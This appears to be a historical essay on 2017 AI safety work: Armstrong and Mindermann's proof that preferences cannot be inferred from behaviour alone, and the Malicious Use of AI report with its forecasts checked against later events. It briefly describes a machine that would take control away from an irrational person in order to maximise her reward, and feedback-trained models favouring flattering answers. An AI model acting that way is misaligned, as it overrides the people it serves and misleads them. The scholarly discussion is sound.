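Most people would probably guess that Anna enjoys cake, also wants to stay healthy, and sometimes gives in to temptation. That guess fits her behaviour too, but nothing she does favours it over the other explanations. Watching her for longer wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine is already given what she would do in every situation. Every reward function fits her behaviour, since it can be combined with a planner that returns "lift, cake" whatever the reward.

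Owain Evans and others had earlier inferred the preferences of simulated people who chose between restaurants and could be tempted by a nearby doughnut shop. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this method considered only six planners, none of them anti-rational. Their own theorem shows that any such method has to assume something, so they don't mean this as a criticism.

How badly could a machine serve Anna if it guessed wrong? The usual measure is *regret*, the difference between the reward she could have had and the reward she gets. If the machine follows a policy $\pi'$ on her behalf, its regret is

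$$\operatorname{Reg}(\pi', R) = V_R^* - V_R^{\pi'},$$

where $V_R^*$ is the value of the best possible policy by her true reward function and $V_R^{\pi'}$ the value of the machine's. Suppose that the best policy scores 1 by $R$ and the worst scores −1, so that regret can be as high as 2. A machine that scores $v$ by $R$ scores $-v$ by $-R$, so its regret is $1-v$ if Anna wants $R$ and $1+v$ if she wants the opposite. One of these is always at least 1. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the general result: whatever the machine does, its worst-case regret is at least half the maximum, and knowing Anna's behaviour doesn't lower this bound.

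### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. This preference, known as Occam's razor, seems like it should help the machine, since an anti-rational Anna sounds absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits Anna has to reproduce everything she does, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for her policy. The programs for the three pairs in the table are hardly longer than that. The indifferent planner is the program for her policy, with a reward of zero added. For the rational pair, a line or two more gives a reward of 1 to whatever that program does and 0 to everything else, and makes the planner choose the highest reward. Making the rewards negative and having the planner choose the lowest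 gives the anti-rational pair.

The true pair probably needs a longer program because it also contains information about Anna's mistakes. For each situation, Armstrong and Mindermann take the reward of the action she chooses and subtract the reward of the best action available. In the table, the difference is always 0 for the rational and indifferent pairs and always −1 for the anti-rational pair. For the true pair, it would vary between situations, depending on when she gives in to temptation and how much she minds. If no short program can work out these differences from her behaviour, the true pair is more complex than the other three.

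Even if the true pair were the simplest, the machine couldn't reliably use simplicity to distinguish what Anna wants from its exact opposite, because reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the program.

The step about mistakes is open to challenge, because the true pair could be complicated without a shorter one existing. People may really choose by wanting things and planning imperfectly to get them, in which case the true pair could be the shortest one that produces their behaviour. The argument also seems to undermine physics, where a "law" that lists everything that ever happens would fit the data as well as the real laws do. One reply is that physicists mainly want to predict events, while the machine has to identify which part of the pair to serve. Predictions can't show which part that is, since all the pairs that fit Anna predict her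 behaviour equally well. But physicists also want to know what would have happened if things had been different, so the comparison is partly fair. The theorem that every reward function fits does not depend on this dispute.

The December 2017 version stated as a theorem that the true pair was more complex, assuming that no short program could find the mistakes. The published version, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, states this as a conjecture. It also adds an argument that the razor would still be insufficient if complexity included a program's running time as well as its length. A section on machines that override people's choices moved to an appendix. It shows that a machine that perfectly served an irrational person's reward function would take control away from her, because she would collect more reward if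 it made her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their mathematics does not yet account for self-determination.

### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

A machine needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions* to choose between pairs that fit equally well, and it can't learn these from observation. They compare this to David Hume's argument that facts about what is can't by themselves establish what ought to be. Their example is a contestant at a spelling bee who gets a letter wrong, swears, calls himself an idiot and blushes. It's obvious to us that he wanted to spell the word correctly, but the machine can't infer this from his behaviour alone, because an anti-rational contestant would behave the same way. It has to assume that expressions of regret or embarrassment are evidence of what a person wants. The designers must also make sure that the machine doesn't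 simply minimise regret, which it might do by preventing people from expressing any.

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small number of such assumptions will be enough, though they don't give a complete list. They reason that people largely agree about which actions are irrational and what emotions mean, and that a machine could learn to make the same judgements.

Looking inside the person's head might also help. In an example from the later version, Alice has a strong poker hand and bets that it is better than Bob's. She may want his money and think she will probably win because her cards are good. Or she may want to please Bob by losing to him, and think his confidence suggests he has an even better hand. The bet is the same either way, but her reasoning would be different. To use that difference, the machine would have to know which process in her brain represents the cards and which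 represents Bob's confidence, and that requires further assumptions.

Learning what people want was also one of the main subjects of the NIPS workshop on aligned AI on 9 December. Paul Christiano gave a talk that afternoon called "Learning from Human Feedback". The programme by Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues, *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, lists Evans's half-hour talk later that afternoon as "Machine Learning for Human Deliberative Judgment". Leike spoke next, on "Learning Reward Functions".

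Reinforcement learning from human feedback also makes a normative assumption. It usually treats the people who judge the answers as rational apart from random slips, so the better an answer is for them, the more likely they are to choose it. This rules out an anti-rational Anna, but it also means that a systematic mistake, such as preferring answers that flatter, counts as something people really want. In 2019 Rohin Shah and others tried to learn the planner from data as well. They still had to assume either that the person was close to rational or that the machine already knew her rewards in some tasks, and they gained much less accuracy than they lost by replacing an exact planner with a learned one. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate have since proved that even a slightly wrong assumption about how people plan can lead to a very wrong reward function.

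## Preparing the report on malicious use of AI

Several FHI researchers spent much of 2017 working on *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018). The report deals with machines that are dangerous because they do exactly what their users want, when those users are thieves, terrorists or secret police. Armstrong's papers deal with a different danger, machines that pursue the wrong goal although their owners mean well.

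### From workshop to report

The work began with a workshop, "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Brundage chaired it for FHI with Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence helped organise it. According to CSER, they invited experts in cybersecurity, AI governance, AI safety, counter-terrorism and law enforcement. The 36 participants met under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

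The first day opened with talks on neglected risks in cybersecurity, AI and robotics. In the afternoon, participants discussed possible attacks in groups, and then possible defences. Some returned the next day, agreed that the field needed a research agenda, and voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and feasible. CSER expected to have the agenda ready within months, but it grew into a report of about 100 pages that took a year.

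Brundage and Avin led the drafting and sent the text to everyone who had attended the workshop and to other experts. Sixteen of the 26 eventual authors had been at the workshop. The ten who joined later included Bobby Filar and Hyrum Anderson of the security company Endgame, who had researched how machine learning could get past malware detectors. Seven of the authors gave FHI as an affiliation. Others came from CSER, OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital-rights group) and the Center for a New American Security (a think tank in Washington). Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, counted 14 institutions in all.

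The Future of Humanity Institute wrote in its Q3 update that Brundage was "in the process of completing" the report, but the text shows that he and his co-authors kept working on it for months. It contains a chart retrieved on 25 August 2017 and cites a BBC story of 21 November and a preprint from January 2018. A passage on how Reddit and other websites cracked down on "deepfakes", videos in which software puts one person's face on another's body, seems to be later still, since Reddit banned its main deepfake forum on 7 February 2018, two weeks before the report came out.

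The clearest evidence of work on the report between October and December is a notice dated 3 November from EA Global (2017), a conference series of the effective altruism movement. It advertises a talk by Avin on the workshop's findings, "just before a big report comes out". The report was apparently almost finished, but it didn't come out for another three and a half months. There is no public record of why it took so long, when the draft went out for comment, or how the comments changed it. The authors' names appear in order of contribution, but this doesn't show when each person did the work. FHI left the report out of its Q4 update.

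The partners released the report on 20 and 21 February 2018. OpenAI's *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018) describes "almost a year of sustained work" with the other groups. GovAI later wrote that more than 50 news outlets covered the report. "We ultimately ended up with a lot more questions than answers," Brundage said in a news story carried by Carrier Management (2018).

### How AI changes an attack

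Brundage and colleagues considered only deliberate harm from technology that already existed, at least as a demonstration, or was plausible within five years. They left out accidents, mass unemployment, and races or runaway conflicts between parties who mean no harm, which were Dafoe's main concerns. They also left out the concentration of power in whoever controls AI, although some people at the workshop thought this was the biggest threat.

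The report's argument starts from a few properties of AI. A trained system can often do a task more cheaply than a person, and sometimes better than any person could. Copies of the system can do the task many times over. AI lets an attacker stay anonymous and far from the victim. New methods spread fast because researchers publish them. AI systems also have weaknesses that people don't, such as misreading a road sign after someone has changed a few pixels in the image.

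From these properties the report derives three changes. The first is that existing threats expand. Its main example is spear phishing, in which a fraudster sends a message tailored to one victim. If a message costs $c$ to prepare, works with probability $p$ and brings in $v$ when it works, it pays only when

$$pv > c, \quad \text{or} \quad v > \frac{c}{p}.$$

In a hypothetical example, researching a target and writing them a fraudulent message costs £40, and one message in twenty succeeds. Only people who can lose more than £800 are then worth targeting. If software does the same work for 4p, the threshold falls to 80p, and almost everyone becomes a target. More criminals can also afford to try, including ones who don't speak the victim's language.

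AI also makes new threats possible. It could steer every drone in a large swarm, which no team of people could do, and imitate a stranger's voice, which few people can. An organisation that adopts AI also acquires its weaknesses, and if thousands of machines run the same software, one attack could make them all fail at once. Finally, Brundage and colleagues expected the typical attack to become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace, and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems.

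They applied this to three domains. *Digital security* concerns attacks on computers and on the people who use them. *Physical security* concerns attacks on people and infrastructure, mostly with drones and other robots. They expected attackers to have the advantage here for a time, because cheap robots were spreading around the world while the defences were expensive and protected only a few sites. *Political security* concerns surveillance, propaganda and faked evidence. People might believe realistic fake videos, and a politician caught in a real video could call it fake.

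The four recommendations are general. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. Researchers should take the possible misuse of their work seriously and warn the people affected. The field should borrow methods from areas with more experience, especially computer security, where "red teams" attack their own organisation's systems to find faults. More kinds of people should take part in the discussion.

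Brundage and colleagues disagreed among themselves on many points and left open whether attackers or defenders would win in the long run. They thought defence should do well where a solution is visible, needs little coordination and suits the interests of those who must pay for it, as with the spam filters that large email companies run for all their customers. It should do worse where the target is a person's judgement, since a software update can't fix manipulation. They also thought the most catastrophic attacks, such as one on a weapons facility, were the least likely, because governments and large companies would protect themselves first. Individuals, small firms and poor countries would have to wait for others to build protection into the products they use.

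### Whether to publish dangerous research

In the most disputed part of the report, Brundage and colleagues asked whether researchers in some areas should assess how a capability could be misused before deciding how much to release. In 2017 most machine-learning researchers published their methods and many published their code, so others could often reproduce a new algorithm within days or weeks. Researchers could instead choose how much to share, from a vague description of an achievement, to an outline of the algorithm, to the code with a trained model and a tutorial. Sharing more reduces the skill needed to copy the work. Computer security researchers already do something similar, and usually warn the makers of a faulty program before publishing the fault.

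The report suggests two other ways to limit access. A company could let customers use a system over the internet without giving them the software, and limit how fast they use it or cut off anyone who abuses it. Or researchers could share risky results only with organisations that meet certain standards. Each has a drawback. Central control gives the company more power, for instance, and a determined customer may be able to copy the system by studying its answers. Brundage and colleagues offered all of this as questions to investigate. They warned that companies might use safety as an excuse for commercial secrecy, and asked anyone who withheld research to explain why in public. They also advised caution about repeating the export controls that governments had once placed on cryptography.

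Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, objected even to this. He said in E-Commerce Times' *AI’s Malicious Potential Front and Center in New Report* that restrictions could slow AI development and abandon a model of innovation that had worked well, and that few people try to use AI for harm. Restrictions would hinder research, as the report acknowledges, but the small number of attackers is less reassuring if AI lets each of them attack thousands of people. Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, one of the report's authors, said in the same article that with most technologies it is fine to wait until a system is in wide use before worrying about misuse, but not when the precautions will take many years to put in place.

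Advocates of open research have two stronger objections. The first is that publication helps defenders as well as attackers, since it's hard to build a detector for something you have never seen. The second is that withholding a result achieves little if somebody else is about to find it. Brundage and colleagues partly accepted the second objection. They thought that well-funded attackers could steal whatever they wanted, and claimed only that restrictions, along with better security, would reduce the risk from less capable attackers. Delaying those attackers helps only if defenders use the time to prepare.

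Bostrom also worried about openness, in a 2017 paper that Sandberg credits with laying out key issues in the debate. He thought more openness would mostly be beneficial in the short term, but that publishing source code and scientific results could leave several developers at nearly the same stage when very advanced AI arrives. That would make them more likely to neglect safety in a race with each other.

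### From GPT-2 to cryptography

OpenAI tried staged publication in February 2019, a year after the report, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. Brundage had by then moved to OpenAI, and he, Clark and Dario Amodei, another of the report's authors, helped write the announcement. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text, so it at first released only a small version. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November, when OpenAI wrote that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two computer scientists from Brown University had already published a replica of the full model in August.

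Critics had said that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger and keeping a useful tool from other researchers, and they could point out that the danger did not materialise. Supporters of the staged release could reply that it delayed the full model by only nine months, and that the lack of misuse might only mean GPT-2 was too weak to be worth misusing.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), by Toby Shevlane and Dafoe, traces much of the criticism to computer security, where people have long argued for prompt and full disclosure. Researchers at the University of Washington, for example, built a model called Grover to generate fake news because they thought defenders need to imitate an attacker. Grover recognised its own articles with 92% accuracy, against 73% for the best other detectors. But Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that the precedent applies to AI. Publishing a software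 flaw often favours defence because the maker can fix it, usually within weeks. There may be no such fix for a society that is vulnerable to convincing lies. They think the right policy depends on whether defenders can use the knowledge and whether attackers would have found it anyway, both of which vary by field.

In 2020, OpenAI kept its next model, GPT-3, on its own servers and sold access to it, much as the report had suggested. This became the usual arrangement for the most capable American models, for both commercial and safety reasons. Other developers, including the leading Chinese ones, let anyone download their models.

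The latest case concerns cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments. In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. In their "Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography" (December 2026), they did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

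This resembles ordinary disclosure in computer security more than the case of GPT-2 did, because cryptographers can replace a weak method if they hear of it in time. But replacing a widely used method can take years, and while the findings stay secret, few outsiders can judge how urgent the work is. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in "In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less" (December 2026), argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, since no one can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies.

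### The forecasts since 2018

Brundage and colleagues described scenarios without giving probabilities, and warned that some might never happen, so nobody can score the scenarios as Levermore scored the expert survey. The five-year period they considered ended in February 2023, three months after the launch of ChatGPT.

The report's predictions about digital attacks were right about the direction of change, but the change came late. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, although 62% of respondents in a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, had expected attackers to use it within a year. Attackers eventually no longer had to choose between scale and quality. In a 2024 experiment by Fred Heiding and others with 101 participants, 54% clicked on a link in messages that AI had researched and written by itself. The rate was the same for messages by human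 experts and 12% for generic ones. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers, whom it believed to be working for the Chinese state, had used its model Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a few. It estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work.

A year later such attacks were common. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre saw "a marked rise" in them from September 2026, CyberScoop reported in "UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks" (November 2026). The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. This strongly supports the report's forecast that existing threats would expand, but does not so far support its forecast of new kinds of attack. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency had seen, which fits the report's view that computers are easier to protect than people.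 The attacks also bear on the dispute over openness, because neither open nor closed models had kept out the attackers, who were using cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones.

Attacks have not always become harder to trace, at least when the attacker depends on someone else's servers. Anthropic could describe the 2025 campaign in detail because the hackers had run it through Anthropic's service. Defenders have also gained new tools. The report mentions a 2016 contest held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, whose winning program did poorly against human experts. In the 2025 final of a successor contest, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, as well as 18 real ones.

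The physical forecasts are harder to judge. Cheap drones have changed warfare and, as Brundage and colleagues expected, now reach targets that once required missiles. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 of them into Russia and struck air bases far from the front. But Ukraine was a state at war, and President Zelensky said each drone had its own pilot. The public record up to the end of 2025 contains no terrorist attack with an autonomous swarm, and no assassination like the one in the report's story, where a cleaning robot kills a finance minister. It's unclear whether defences, a lack of skill or a lack of interest explains this.

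The report also largely missed the danger that AI could help people make biological or chemical weapons, the physical threat that AI companies now guard against most closely. It treats biotechnology mainly as a field with useful experience of handling risky research. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people who have basic technical training make such weapons. A chatbot that can advise on almost anything was hard to foresee in 2017, when the best-known AI systems each did one thing.

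Deepfake videos appeared sooner than expected, while the report was still in draft, although, as Clark told Carrier Management, they were used in pornography rather than propaganda. Political uses followed. In 2025 someone used AI to imitate the voice of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, in messages to officials including three foreign ministers.

The forecast about finely targeted persuasion has proved less accurate. Kobi Hackenburg and others tested 19 language models on almost 77,000 people in Britain and published the results in *Science* in December 2025. Conversations with the models changed people's political views, but tailoring the arguments to the individual added little. Training a model to persuade added much more but also made its claims less accurate. An experiment can't show how much such conversations affect an election, where people hear from many sides and can ignore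 a chatbot.

Brundage and colleagues considered AI surveillance most worrying in authoritarian states, but most of the evidence about it is fragmentary. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts, probably Chinese, whose users had worked on a tool to monitor social media for anti-China protests in Western countries. OpenAI could see what the users typed into ChatGPT, but not whether the tool worked or whom it was used against.
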